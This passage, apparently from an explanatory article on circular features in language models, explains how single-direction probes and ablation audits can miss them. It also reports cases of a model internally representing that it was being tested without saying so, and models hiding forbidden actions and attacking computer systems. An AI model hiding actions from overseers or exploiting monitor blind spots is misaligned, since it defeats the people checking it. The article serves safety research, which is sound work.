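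None of these figures measures how much of a model's ordinary activations or behaviour depends on multidimensional features. Researchers could estimate this by removing all the known subspaces that contain such features while a model processes ordinary text, then comparing the damage with the effect of removing single directions that span the same total number of dimensions. The estimate would still miss any multidimensional features that nobody had found.

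### What a monitor could miss

Developers can use probes to monitor a model's activations for signs of unwanted behaviour. A probe that reads one direction can work well on a circular representation if its training data include the value that matters. For example, one weighted sum can detect Wednesday on a circle of weekdays. The probe can fail when its training data cover only part of the circle.

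Suppose a model represents the four stages of a repeating process at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle. A monitor trained to distinguish the first stage from the third measures the cosine of the angle. The cosine is zero at both the second and fourth stages, so the monitor gives the same output for both, even if only one of them is dangerous. A property that only the first and third stages share is even harder to detect, because both pairs of opposite stages average to the centre of the circle and no threshold along a single direction separates one pair from the other.

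An auditor can make a similar mistake when removing a direction to test whether a model depends on it. Removing u from the weekday circle leaves the coordinate along v, which is different for all seven days. The model could still use the day, and the auditor might conclude that it never used the circle. Removing the whole plane would avoid this mistake.

These are hypothetical failures. The circles in this literature carry days, months, digits and hues, which are not what a safety monitor looks for.

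A tool can also be useful without identifying any plane. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Such a description could name the day of the week even if nobody knew about the circle. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

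### A change of priorities

Some leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Its authors include Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, and Engels, who led the study of the weekday circles.

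The Anthropic team that produced the line-break study described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

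Lindsey's reasons concern the needs of safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but does not attribute the change to circles. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
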